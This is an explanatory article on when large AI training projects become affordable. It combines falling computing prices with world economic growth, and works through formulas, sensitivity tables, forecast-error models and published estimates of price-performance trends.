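# Falling computing costs, world economic growth and the affordability of large AI projects

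## The argument that large AI projects become affordable

Some AI projects would cost more than anyone can pay today. One argument in AI forecasting is that they will become affordable with time, because computing gets cheaper every year and the world economy grows, so a project of a fixed size costs a shrinking share of world output. For example, a project that would cost 1% of world output in 2026 would cost about $1.28 trillion, or nearly 4% of a year's output for the United States, the largest economy. The argument can be used to estimate when many organisations could pay for the same project without special effort. With one common set of input figures, that date is about 21 years away.

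### Basic terms

Developers make an AI model in a training run, a single large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. They measure the work in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. The largest training run up to 2023 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. That estimate comes from the Direct Approach model, a forecasting model published in 2023 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

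Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. The price per operation also depends on how long the hardware stays in use. In the Direct Approach model, a top chip of 2023 costs $5,000 and performs roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations before its owner replaces it, or 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that price, $1.28 trillion would buy about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times the compute used in the largest training run of 2023.

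The price halving time is the number of years it takes for the price of a fixed amount of computation to fall by half. With a halving time of 2.5 years, the price drops by about 24% a year.

World output, or world GDP, is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It can also be counted as the total income that people and firms earn by producing goods and services, which is the World Bank's definition of GDP as carried by Our World in Data. In its latest forecasts, from October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put that year's world output at just over $128 trillion. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) breaks that total down by country and lists the United States at $32.64 trillion.

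A figure in real terms excludes the effect of inflation. This adjustment matters even over one year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) shows world output rising from $118.2 trillion in 2025 to $126.3 trillion in 2026. That is a 6.9% rise in current dollars, but real growth at market exchange rates is only 2.6%. Inflation and currency movements account for the difference.

### Five premises and a conclusion

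Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The project needs a fixed amount of computation, whenever someone carries it out.
2. Computation is most of its cost.
3. The price of computation falls at a steady rate.
4. World output grows by about 5% a year.
5. Funders will spend a given share of world output on the project.

Therefore the project becomes affordable at a date that anyone can calculate from these figures.

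The first premise describes a fixed-size project, one that needs a set amount of computation. The calculation does not apply as it stands to the largest AI project of each year (a frontier project), because the size of that project changes from year to year. Fixing the amount of computation also leaves out algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that lower the computation needed for a given result. If methods improve, the project gets cheaper sooner than the argument implies.

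The premises also do not establish whether the computation would be enough for what the funders want. Epoch AI's guide separates the question of how much computation it takes to train advanced AI from the question of which year someone could afford that much. The five premises concern only the second question. A person could accept all of them and still think the $1.28 trillion project would produce nothing of value.

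The argument requires computation to be almost all of the project's cost, not just most of it. Suppose that a tenth of the $1.28 trillion goes on salaries, and that salaries rise in step with world output. The project can then never cost less than 0.1% of world output, however cheap chips become. For the cost to fall to 0.001% of world output, everything that does not get cheaper along with computation must come to less than a thousandth of today's bill, or $1.28 billion. That is believable for staff, if a bigger computation does not need a bigger team, but harder to believe for buildings and electricity. The "price of computation" in the argument therefore has to include the cost of housing and powering the chips, and their combined price has to fall at the steady rate.

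The 5% in the fourth premise is a round number, and it is high if it means real growth. The IMF's October forecast for 2026 is 3.1%, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

The last premise concerns a share of output rather than a sum of money. Economic growth enters the argument because the same share amounts to more dollars as the world gets richer.

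### The formula

The cost share is the project's total cost divided by one year's world output, so a project that spends 0.2% of world output a year for five years has a cost share of 1%.

Two rates drive the calculation. Let r be the rate at which the price of computation falls, and g the rate at which world output grows, both expressed as continuous rates:

r = ln 2 / (price halving time)

g = ln(1 + annual growth rate)

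Here ln is the natural logarithm, and exp, which appears below, is its inverse. After t years, the project costs exp(−rt) times what it costs today, and world output is exp(gt) times what it is today. Dividing the cost by the output gives

cost share after t years = present cost share × exp(−(r + g)t)

To find the wait, choose a threshold, meaning the cost share at which the project counts as affordable. Put it on the left-hand side and solve for t:

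wait in years = ln(present cost share / threshold) / (r + g)

The rate at which computing costs fall and the rate at which the world economy grows add together, so inflation drops out if both are measured in current dollars or both in constant dollars. If prices in general rise by 3% a year, computation gets cheaper more slowly in current dollars, but world output grows faster in current dollars, and the two effects cancel. Combining a halving time in constant dollars with a growth rate in current dollars counts inflation as economic growth and gives a date that is too early.

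The Direct Approach model uses the same arithmetic with more factors. For each future year, Epoch AI multiplies the money spent on a training run by the FLOP that a dollar buys and by a factor for better algorithms. If the product exceeds the computation needed, the project is feasible in that year. With the algorithm factor fixed at 1 and spending set to a constant share of world output, this test reduces to the formula above. However, spending in the model starts from an estimated $61 million for the largest run of 2023 and takes a number of years to climb towards its ceiling, while the simple formula assumes that funders will pay the full share as soon as it is enough.

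### The baseline case

In this worked example, computing costs halve every 2.5 years, roughly the figure that the researcher Ajeya Cotra used in her 2020 "Bio Anchors" forecast of advanced AI, and the world economy grows 5% a year. The project initially costs 1% of world output, and the threshold for a routine expense is 0.001%.

Then r = 0.693 / 2.5 = 0.277, and g = ln 1.05 = 0.049, so r + g = 0.326. The project's share of world output must fall a thousandfold, from 1% to 0.001%, and ln 1,000 = 6.91. The wait is 6.91 / 0.326, or 21.2 years. A project that would take 1% of world output in 2026 becomes routine in about 2047.

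One can check the result by multiplication. Over 21.2 years, the price of computation falls by a factor of about 356 and world output grows by a factor of 2.8, so the project's cost relative to world output falls by a factor of about 1,000. By then the project costs $3.6 billion in 2026 dollars, in a world economy that produces about $360 trillion a year.

The threshold of 0.001% of world output therefore rises from $1.28 billion in 2026 to $3.6 billion by the end of the wait, as the world economy grows. The argument depends on the budgets of the organisations concerned growing along with it. If they did not, and an ordinary expense still meant $1.28 billion in today's money, only falling computing prices would make the project more affordable, and the wait would be about 25 years.

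All these dollar figures for output use market exchange rates. The IMF's April tables also value world output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries, and put 2026 output at $222.8 trillion on that measure. The same $1.28 trillion would then be 0.57% of world output, and the share would fall to 0.001% a little under two years sooner. Market rates suit the argument better because chips trade internationally, so low prices for local services don't make them cheaper in poorer countries.

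### Three grades of affordability

A project can be "affordable" in very different senses. In the loosest sense, the richest funders in the world could pay for it once. In a stricter sense, one large organisation could pay for it alone. The routine threshold in the worked example is stricter still and requires that many organisations can pay without special effort. The table tracks the baseline project from the loosest of these levels to the strictest. The cut-offs between levels are a matter of choice, and readers can use the dollar columns to judge whether they are sensible.

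| Wait | Cost share | The same share of 2026 output | Price of the project at that date, in 2026 dollars | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $1.28 trillion | $1.28 trillion | Possible once for the richest funders |
| 7 years | 0.1% | $128 billion | $181 billion | |
| 14 years | 0.01% | $12.8 billion | $25.5 billion | Within reach of one large organisation |
| 21 years | 0.001% | $1.28 billion | $3.6 billion | Routine for many |
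| 28 years | 0.0001% | $128 million | $510 million | |
| 35 years | 0.00001% | $12.8 million | $72 million | |

Calling a project that costs 1% of world output "possible" for anyone is already generous. Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest country's output. Using Voronoi's figure for the United States, that would be $326 billion, or about a quarter of 1% of world output. The baseline project's cost falls to 1% of US output after roughly four years, if the United States keeps its present share of the world economy.

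In the Direct Approach model, which has a wider range, Epoch AI tentatively put the most that anyone would spend on one training run at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output (80% interval). The baseline project is affordable now at the upper end of that range and in about 13 years at the lower end. Even the lower end is more than ten times the routine threshold, because the model is about the first year in which anybody could pay, and routine affordability comes later.

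The grade of affordability a forecaster has in mind also makes a practical difference. If only one or two governments can afford a project, their decisions determine whether it happens, but once many organisations can afford it, a refusal by any one of them matters much less.

In the baseline case, a project's cost share falls tenfold about every 7 years and a hundredfold about every 14, wherever the project starts. So a project that would take an entire year of world output today, a hundred times the size of the baseline project, becomes routine in about 35 years, only 14 years after the baseline project. A large part of the argument's appeal is that misjudging a project's size by a factor of 100 shifts the date by only 14 years, which is tolerable when nobody knows the size very well. But this depends on the two rates continuing for a very long time. At a halving time of 2.5 years, computing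 costs must halve more than eight times in a row for the baseline project and fourteen times for the larger one.

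## How far each trend moves the date

The baseline wait of 21 years depends on four inputs: how fast computing prices fall, how fast world output grows, what the project costs today, and what share of output counts as affordable. Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most. The growth rate of the world economy makes little difference while computing prices fall quickly, but if prices stop falling, only growth can make the project affordable.

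### Waits under different rates

The table gives the wait for the baseline project, whose cost has to fall from 1% of world output to 0.001%. Prices and growth are adjusted for inflation.

| Price halving time | Fall in price per year | Wait with no growth | Wait with 3% growth | Wait with 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 years | 33% | 17 years | 16 years | 15 years |
| 2.5 years | 24% | 25 years | 23 years | 21 years |
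| 4.1 years | 16% | 41 years | 35 years | 32 years |
| 10 years | 7% | 100 years | 70 years | 58 years |
| Constant price | 0% | Never | 234 years | 142 years |

A halving time of 1.74 years matches the pace Epoch AI measured for AI chips between 2023 and 2025. The 10-year row represents a severe slowdown.

Raising world economic growth from zero to 5% a year brings the date forward by less than four years if computing prices halve every 2.5 years, but by 41 years if they halve every 10 years.

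The wait equals ln 1,000 divided by r + g, where r is the rate at which computing prices fall and g is the rate of economic growth, so the effect of growth depends on its share of that sum. In the baseline case, r is 0.277 and g is 0.049, so growth makes up 15% of the sum. If computing prices take 10 years to halve, r drops to 0.069 and growth's share rises to 41%. The two contribute equally when the halving time is about 14 years, which is also how long an economy growing at 5% takes to double. Growth contributes more than falling prices only when the halving time is longer than that.

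Adding 0.01 to the growth rate g shortens the wait exactly as much as adding 0.01 to r, the rate at which computing costs fall. Growth matters less in practice because its plausible range is much narrower. Raising growth from 3% to 5% adds about 0.02 to g + r, while shortening the halving time of computing costs from 4.1 years to 1.74 years adds about 0.23.

Overestimating how fast prices halve also changes the wait more than underestimating it. The wait is 16 years longer if prices take 5 years to halve instead of 2.5, but only 10 years shorter if they take 1.25. If errors in either direction are equally likely, the average wait is therefore longer than the central figure.

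Falling prices also limit how much a wrong estimate of the project's size moves the date. If the price of computing halves every 10 years, an estimate that is off by a factor of 100 moves the date by 39 years, compared with 14 in the baseline. If the price stays constant, the same error moves the date by 94 years, even with 5% economic growth.

### The same rates over 50 years

The gap between the two trends is easier to see over a longer stretch.

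| Trend | Change after 50 years |
|---|---|
| Price halves every 1.74 years | Falls about 450 million-fold |
| Price halves every 2.5 years | Falls about a million-fold |
| Price halves every 4.1 years | Falls about 4,700-fold |
| Price halves every 10 years | Falls 32-fold |
| World output grows 5% a year | Rises 11.5-fold |
| World output grows 3% a year | Rises 4.4-fold |

After 50 years, a world economy that grows at 5% a year is 2.6 times as large as one that grows at 3%. Computing prices that halve every 2.5 years fall by the same factor in about three and a half years, so half a century of faster growth increases the computing the world can afford by about as much as three and a half years of falling prices.

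The halving time of computing prices affects the date much more than economic growth does. Over fifty years, prices halve 20 times if each halving takes 2.5 years, but only about 12 times if each takes 4.1 years, so the final prices differ by a factor of about 220. World output would have to grow by 17% a year instead of 5% to make up that difference. Both halving times look like steady, rapid progress to someone buying a computer, and a few years of noisy price data may not be enough to tell them apart.

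### A published estimate at a constant price

Leaving out the fall in computing prices can lengthen the forecast wait from decades to more than a century. In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) estimated the cost of building an AI whose scientific papers could pass as human work. Liu proposes counting artificial general intelligence (AGI) as having arrived when AI scientists can get their papers through peer review.

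Liu estimates that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, can write about 150 words before a reader could say with odds of ten to one that a machine wrote them. A typical scientific paper has about 4,000 words, or 27 times as many. Under Liu's formula relating computation to the quality of a model's text, doubling the length takes roughly 100 times the computation, so training a model that could write a full paper to the same standard would take about two billion times as much as training GPT-4. Liu assumes that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, so the larger model would cost $2 × 10¹⁶, or 200 years of world output at its 2023 level.

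Liu next supposes that the world devotes half of its output to the project, a share taken from the major combatants of the Second World War, and that output grows by 2% a year forever. Paying for the project would then take 110 years, until 2133. A footnote gives the equation behind that date:

200 = sum of 0.5 × 1.02ᵏ, for k = 0, 1, 2, … up to x

Each term is one year's spending, measured in units of 2023 world output. The terms add up to 200 when x is about 110. Liu adds up more than a century of spending but holds the price of computation at its 2023 level.

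If output grows at 5% instead of 2% and nothing else changes, the date moves closer, but the spending still takes about 62 years to cover the project's full cost.

If the economy still grows at Liu's 2% but computing prices halve every 2.5 years, then in about 20 years the world could buy all the computation out of a single year's spending. The project's present cost is 200 years of output, which is 400 times the threshold of half a year's output. The natural logarithm of 400 is 5.99, and dividing it by r + g, which is 0.297, gives the wait of about 20 years.

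This comparison reflects more than falling prices, because Liu let spending accumulate and the 20-year figure excludes earlier years' spending. If the world buys computation every year at that year's price, and all of it counts towards the project, the wait is about 17 years. Falling prices alone therefore cut the wait from 110 years to about 17.

Falling computing prices also make the answer less sensitive to Liu's other assumptions. Liu's figure of $10 million for GPT-4 looks low next to Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which puts the cost of the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million. Using the higher figure lengthens Liu's estimate from 110 years to almost 200 if computing prices stay constant, but only from 20 years to 26 if they fall.

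Liu concludes from the cost that the first AGI will not be a scaled-up GPT. Falling prices weaken that conclusion but don't overturn it. Spending half of world output would be an effort on a wartime scale, which few people would expect for a language model. If funders will spend only 1% of a year's output, the wait is 33 years, until about 2056. The project becomes routine, at 0.001% of output, after about 57 years, and by then somebody may well have found a cheaper way to get the same result. The calculation does show that a cost of 200 years of world output is not a permanent barrier.

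### How forecast errors grow

The calculations so far use a fixed number for each rate, but computing prices may not halve every 2.5 years for the next two decades. Even if they do on average, they will fall faster in some years than in others. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors in this kind of forecast tend to be and checked the result against the price histories of dozens of technologies.

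They describe a Moore-type trend as a random walk with drift. In this model, the logarithm of the price changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock:

log price this year = log price last year + μ + shock

The steady amount μ is called the drift, and it is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. In the baseline case, μ is −0.277 a year. The shocks average zero, and their typical size is K, the standard deviation.

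The more familiar method fits a straight line to the logarithms of past prices and treats each year's distance from the line as noise. A bad year then has no lasting effect, because the next price should be back near the line. In a random walk, if prices fail to fall for a year, every later price is higher than it would otherwise have been, and shocks from different years accumulate.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it. This average depends only on the first and last prices in the record, because everything in between cancels out. If the shocks are independent of each other, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, measured in the logarithm of the price, is

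K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term inside the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift from a limited record. A mistake in the estimated yearly rate adds to the forecast error every year, so the squared error it causes grows with the square of the horizon.

The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the price record. With 20 years of past prices, a 20-year forecast has an expected squared error of 40K². With five years of past prices, the error is 100K², and four-fifths of it comes from uncertainty about the drift. This is a reason to distrust long forecasts based on a few recent years of chip prices, however quickly or slowly prices fell in those years.

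Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts as if from various dates in the past. They had usable price histories for 53 technologies, from industrial chemicals to transistors. Using only the previous five yearly changes each time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead and compared them with the actual prices.

The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that shocks partly persist, with 63% of one year's surprise carrying over into the next year's change, so slow years tend to follow slow years. They chose the 63% to fit the errors, but that single value fitted well at nearly every horizon, which was not guaranteed.

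Longer price records produced better forecasts, up to the 16 years tested in most detail. Some evidence suggested that prices more than about 11 years ahead fell slightly less than forecast, but few of the records are long enough to check this.

Computing hardware was among the faster-improving technologies and also among the noisier ones. Across the sample, K rises with the speed of improvement, and the fitted line implies a K of about 0.23 for a technology whose price halves every 2.5 years. The typical yearly shock is then about a quarter of the price, as large as the average yearly fall.

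These results can put a range around the baseline wait. Suppose a forecaster has 20 years of past prices, shocks carry over as Farmer and Lafond found, and world output grows at exactly 5%. The forecast price after 21 years is typically wrong by a factor of about 8 in either direction. The project has about a two-thirds chance of becoming routine after 16 to 29 years, and about a 95% chance of becoming routine after 13 to 44 years. Lowering growth to 3%, by comparison, adds a little over one year to the central estimate.

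Even this range may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out. The tests therefore measure how reliable trends are among technologies that kept improving, and are less informative about the risk that a trend stops altogether. Some of the price histories contain sudden changes of trend, which count towards the measured errors, but the model doesn't treat them separately.

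Switching to another forecasting rule removes little of the uncertainty. The main alternative is Wright's law, which predicts a product's cost from the total number of units ever made instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two rules on past data and finds that their errors mostly have the same sign and a similar size.

### When it pays to wait for cheaper machines

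One reason to delay a project is that it is not affordable yet. Another is that people who could start a long project today may finish sooner if they wait and buy faster machines.

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory, works out when a researcher would finish a computation sooner by waiting to buy a faster computer. The paper is partly a joke about going to the beach instead of computing, but its mathematics is sound. It assumes that the researcher has a fixed sum to spend on one computer, and that the speed this sum buys doubles every 18 months.

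Let N be the time that the job would take on a computer bought today, s the time spent waiting, and h the halving time. After the wait the new computer is 2^(s/h) times as fast, so the job is finished at

finishing time = s + N × 2^(−s/h)

Waiting one more month adds a month to the first term and shortens the second. At the very start, each month of waiting shortens the run by N × ln 2 / h months. Waiting therefore brings the finish forward only if that number is greater than one, which means

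N > h / ln 2

For a halving time of 18 months, the limit is about 26 months. Anyone with a shorter job should start at once. For a longer one, setting the derivative of the finishing time to zero gives the best wait:

best wait = (h / ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2 / h)

A researcher whose job would take 41.2 months on today's computers finishes soonest by waiting a year to start. The job then takes 26 months on a new computer and ends 3.25 months earlier than if it had started immediately. After the best wait, the run always takes h / ln 2, so a larger job only lengthens the wait.

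At the baseline halving time of 2.5 years, a computation is worth starting now only if it would take no more than 3.6 years. One that would take 100 years on today's hardware would finish soonest if it started 12 years from now. It would then run for 3.6 years and finish in under 16 years from today.

The same rule applies if a small funder takes on the baseline project. Suppose the project takes one year on $1.28 trillion worth of computers. An organisation with $1.28 billion could buy a thousandth of them today and would need 1,000 years. Its best plan is to wait about 20 years, buy the machines, and run them for 3.6 years. It would finish after about 24 years, two years sooner than if it waited until it could do the job in one year. This assumes that the machines last for the whole run and that their owner can afford the electricity.

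The saving also depends on prices falling throughout the wait. *Simulations* (2012), which presents the same rule for scientific computing, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Waiting to start a job just over the limit risks more time than it can save. The researcher with the 41.2-month job gains 3.25 months if the trend holds and loses 12 if it stops at once. For the 100-year job, waiting could save 84 years but risks losing only 12.

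Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, used the same reasoning to work out how long an AI developer should train a model. They fixed the finishing date instead of the size of the job, and looked for the starting date that gives the most computation for the money. The best length is again h / ln 2, which is 3.55 years if the speed that a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years.

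Improving algorithms are another reason to start late, because a developer who begins early may be stuck with older methods. Adding the rate of algorithmic progress that Sevilla and colleagues used cuts the best length to 1.2 years. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with a faster rate, a threefold gain per year, and got 8.6 months.

Developers do not seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the model on 95 past training runs. The longest lasted six months, which is within all but the tightest of the model's limits. But the chips were on average about two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the speed developers got for their money. Developers trying to get the most computation per dollar would not have bought such old chips.

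Part of the explanation is that new chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a short run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. Developers can also rent chips, or keep using the ones they bought after a run ends, so the timing of a purchase matters less. In a reply to the test, Epoch AI still defended the limit as an upper bound, but said developers mostly weigh the benefit of further training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late.

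The waiting calculation leaves out what a funder loses by getting the result later. In the baseline case, putting off an affordable project for a year saves about 24% of the computing bill. A funder who would lose more than that from the delay has no reason to wait.

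## How fast the price of computing has fallen

Estimates of the price halving time, the more important of the two rates, range from under one year to almost five years for the period since the Second World War. They differ partly because prices fell much faster in some decades than in others. Much of the remaining difference arises because researchers measured different things.

### Four trends under one name

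Strictly, Moore's law is about the number of transistors, the tiny switches on a chip. In the usual version, the number per chip doubles every 18 to 24 months (Coyle and Hampton 2023, *Twenty-first century progress in computing*). People also use the name loosely for trends in the speed of a chip, the speed that a dollar of hardware buys, and the price of renting a chip for an hour.

Coyle and Hampton found that test scores for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, rose more slowly than Moore's law in every period. CPU performance grew roughly a hundredfold from 2000 to 2023, doubling about every three and a half years.

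Speed per dollar can grow more slowly than speed, because faster chips often cost more. According to Epoch AI, the GB300, a 2025 chip from the leading AI chip maker Nvidia, is roughly 200 times as fast as Nvidia's P100 from 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Between those two chips, speed doubled every 1.2 years and speed per dollar every 1.8 years.

Judging whether large AI projects are affordable requires the full price of a completed computation. Transistor counts and chip speeds don't include price. Speed per dollar of hardware is a much closer measure and has a long record, but it includes only the purchase price. Rent divided by speed is the best measure in principle, because the owner has to recover the cost of electricity, buildings and idle hours from the rent. However, good data on AI chip rents go back only a few years, and rents also change with demand.

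### The long record

Computation became about seven trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006, according to the standard history, the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). The paper compares 253 devices, from adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. It measures computing power relative to a person working by hand, who needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. The price covers the machine and its running costs, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year.

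That averages out to a halving every 3.7 years, but the pace varied widely. Prices fell by only a few percent a year until about 1944, then began to drop quickly. The price halved every 2.4 years between the typical machine of the 1970s and that of the 1980s, and every 11 months between the 1980s and the 1990s. A forecaster in the mid-1980s who extended the recent trend would have greatly underestimated how fast prices would fall over the next decade. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) estimates that computer power grew by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, equivalent to a halving time of 1.6 years.

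AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence relevant to AI forecasts, compared Nordhaus's results with three other sets of data. Its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) concludes that the computing power a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every 4 years over the previous quarter century. Since the 1940s, it had grown tenfold every 5 years measured in computer instructions, or every 7.7 years measured in FLOP.

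AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) looked at recent hardware and found a much slower pace than the group had found two years earlier. It covers graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for drawing images that also suit AI because they do many calculations at once. Their theoretical top speed per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years. When speed was measured by running the test programs in the Passmark benchmark, tenfold growth took 12 years.

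These recent figures are less reliable than they look. Manufacturers reported speed on different benchmarks, and many machines had no clear release price. AI Impacts also warned that it had checked for mistakes mainly when a result looked unbelievable, so any remaining errors probably bias the results towards what the researchers expected to find.

Coyle and Hampton, who extended Nordhaus's series to 2022, also found a slowdown, but only from the mid-2010s. The date depends on the type of test. CPUs began to improve more slowly at single tasks around 2005, but the number of tasks they could complete in a given time kept growing at its old rate for another ten years. The second measure is the relevant one for AI training, which splits its work across many processors.

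### Graphics processors from 2006 to 2021

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), writing for Epoch AI, used a much larger sample of 470 GPUs and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). This is very close to the 2.5 years that Cotra assumed two years earlier, and it is the best single piece of evidence for the baseline case.

The analysis also covered two smaller groups of GPUs. The doubling time was 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) for 26 GPUs that researchers had used in well-known machine learning projects, and 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) for the 57 GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in the month they came out.

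The machine learning group may appear to improve faster because AI researchers used GPUs of middling value for money in the early years and some of the best later. The group's trend therefore includes the effect of choosing better-value GPUs as well as improvements in hardware, and buyers who already have the best chips can't repeat the gain from choosing better. The group's interval is also wide enough to include the result for all GPUs.

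The slower pace of the best-value group, by contrast, is statistically significant. If the best chips improve more slowly than the average chip, the average is catching up. Someone planning a huge project would presumably buy the best value available, so the 2.95-year figure arguably fits the affordability argument better than the headline figure does. It is also closer to the result from AI Impacts, which had looked for the cheapest computing on sale.

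The kind of arithmetic can affect the estimate even more than the choice of chips. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite Bergal (2019), which found a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit calculations, 3 years for 16-bit calculations, and 1.8 years for a specialised 16-bit operation. They doubted the last figure because it rested on only nine data points. In their own sample, 16-bit and 32-bit speeds per dollar improved at about the same rate. They concluded that any doubling time below 2 years or above 3 was implausible for the period.

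### AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate divides the combined computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, so chips that buyers spent more on count for more. Performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

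Measuring speed in bit-operations per second makes it possible to compare chips that specialise in different number lengths. A chip's speed in this unit is its maximum number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the best-selling AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Both equal about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At the chip's 2025 price of $26,000, that is 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar.

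Almost all of the improvement came from new chips. The H100's own performance per dollar rose only about 25% over the three years, after inflation. Average performance per dollar grew by just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300.

This uneven path makes 49% a year look too high as a guide to the future. A straight line fitted to a flat stretch followed by a steep one can rise faster than the data did overall, as it did here. Performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or about 40% a year, which gives a halving time of 2.05 years instead of 1.74. In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, the estimated trend depends only on the first and last values, so 40% would be the right estimate. Epoch AI's interval also leaves out the extra uncertainty that comes from making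 a long forecast from only three years of prices.

Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices these chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside customer would have to pay. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offered two and a half times the performance per dollar of the GB300 at the end of 2025. But the v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together made up only 5% of spending that quarter, so they don't change the average much.

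### How much comes from shorter numbers

A chip can work faster on shorter numbers because each calculation needs less circuitry. The results are less precise, but AI models tolerate a good deal of imprecision. Developers used to train models mostly with 32-bit numbers and have since moved to 16 bits and sometimes fewer. They do this using circuits called tensor cores, which multiply grids of numbers at once.

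Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that 16-bit tensor cores are about ten times faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A later Epoch AI comparison gives average gains of 11 times for 16-bit tensor cores and 13 times for 8-bit ones. It estimates that these low-precision cores account for about half of the overall growth in chip speed since they were introduced.

In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is only seven to nine times as fast as the P100, and it costs 5.5 times as much. A buyer who kept to 32-bit arithmetic would therefore have got at most about 60% more speed per dollar after nine years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 2.46-year estimate uses 32-bit speeds, so it leaves out most of the benefit that AI developers got from changing formats.

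Nvidia has published its own breakdown. Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) shows a thousandfold rise in the speed of a single chip in ten years. A later version of the slides, hosted by the National Academies, extends this to about 5,000-fold in 12 years and splits it into factors that multiply together:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 |
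| More complex instructions, which do more work in one step | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 3 |
| Skipping some multiplications by zero | 2 |
| Larger chips | 2 |

The product is 4,800. On a logarithmic scale, the use of shorter numbers accounts for about 40% of it. Without that, speed would have grown 150-fold, doubling every 1.7 years instead of every year. These are a manufacturer's figures for top speed when running models, and some of the gains don't carry over to price. For example, a chip twice as large also costs more to make.

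The gain from shorter numbers will run out, because a number can't be shorter than one bit. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible. If each doubled the speed, together they would cut the price of computing to a quarter, which is five years of progress at the baseline rate. Models would also have to train well on numbers with only four possible values at 2 bits, or two at 1 bit.

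That limit would barely affect Epoch AI's 49%, because measuring in bit-operations already removes most of the gains from lower-precision number formats. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on an H100, the number of operations doubles at no extra cost, but the bit-operation count stays the same. Whether the switch makes computing cheaper depends on the project. If 8-bit operations do the same job as an equal number of 16-bit ones, the project's computing price has halved.

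The GB300 is an exception. It has the same 16-bit speed as the GB200, another Blackwell chip, but Epoch AI gives it a third more performance per dollar, so the difference must come from its speed on 4-bit numbers. If the GB300 offered only the same performance per dollar as the GB200, the fitted growth rate would drop from 49% to about 43%. It would be nearer 40% if the GB300 is also somewhat more expensive, which seems likely.

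If we use the GB200's value for both chips and compare only the first and last quarters, computing per dollar grew about 33% a year, which means the price of computing halved every 2.4 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found almost exactly the same rate for 2006 to 2021, so the 2023–2025 data are weak evidence that the underlying trend has sped up.

### The rates side by side

The table converts the published rates to halving times. The last column gives the baseline project's wait with 5% economic growth. The first two rows are for measures of chips that exclude price, so they show doubling times instead of halving times and have no entry for the wait.

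| Measure and period | Published rate | Halving time (years) | Baseline wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, Moore's law | Doubles in 18–24 months | 1.5–2 (doubling) | – |
| 16-bit speed per chip, Epoch AI | 36% a year | 2.3 (doubling) | – |
| Price, 1980s to 1990s, Nordhaus | 74% a year, continuous rate | 0.9 | 9 |
| Price, about 1990–2015, AI Impacts | Tenfold in 4 years | 1.2 | 11 |
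| Price, 1940–2001, Nordhaus | 55% a year | 1.6 | 14 |
| AI chips bought 2023–2025, Epoch AI | 49% a year | 1.7 | 15 |
| Same chips, first and last quarters only | 40% a year | 2.05 | 18 |
| Machine learning GPUs, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | Doubles in 2.07 years | 2.1 | 18 |
| FLOP per dollar since the 1940s, AI Impacts | Tenfold in 7.7 years | 2.3 | 20 |
| Price, 1970s to 1980s, Nordhaus | 29% a year, continuous rate | 2.4 | 21 |
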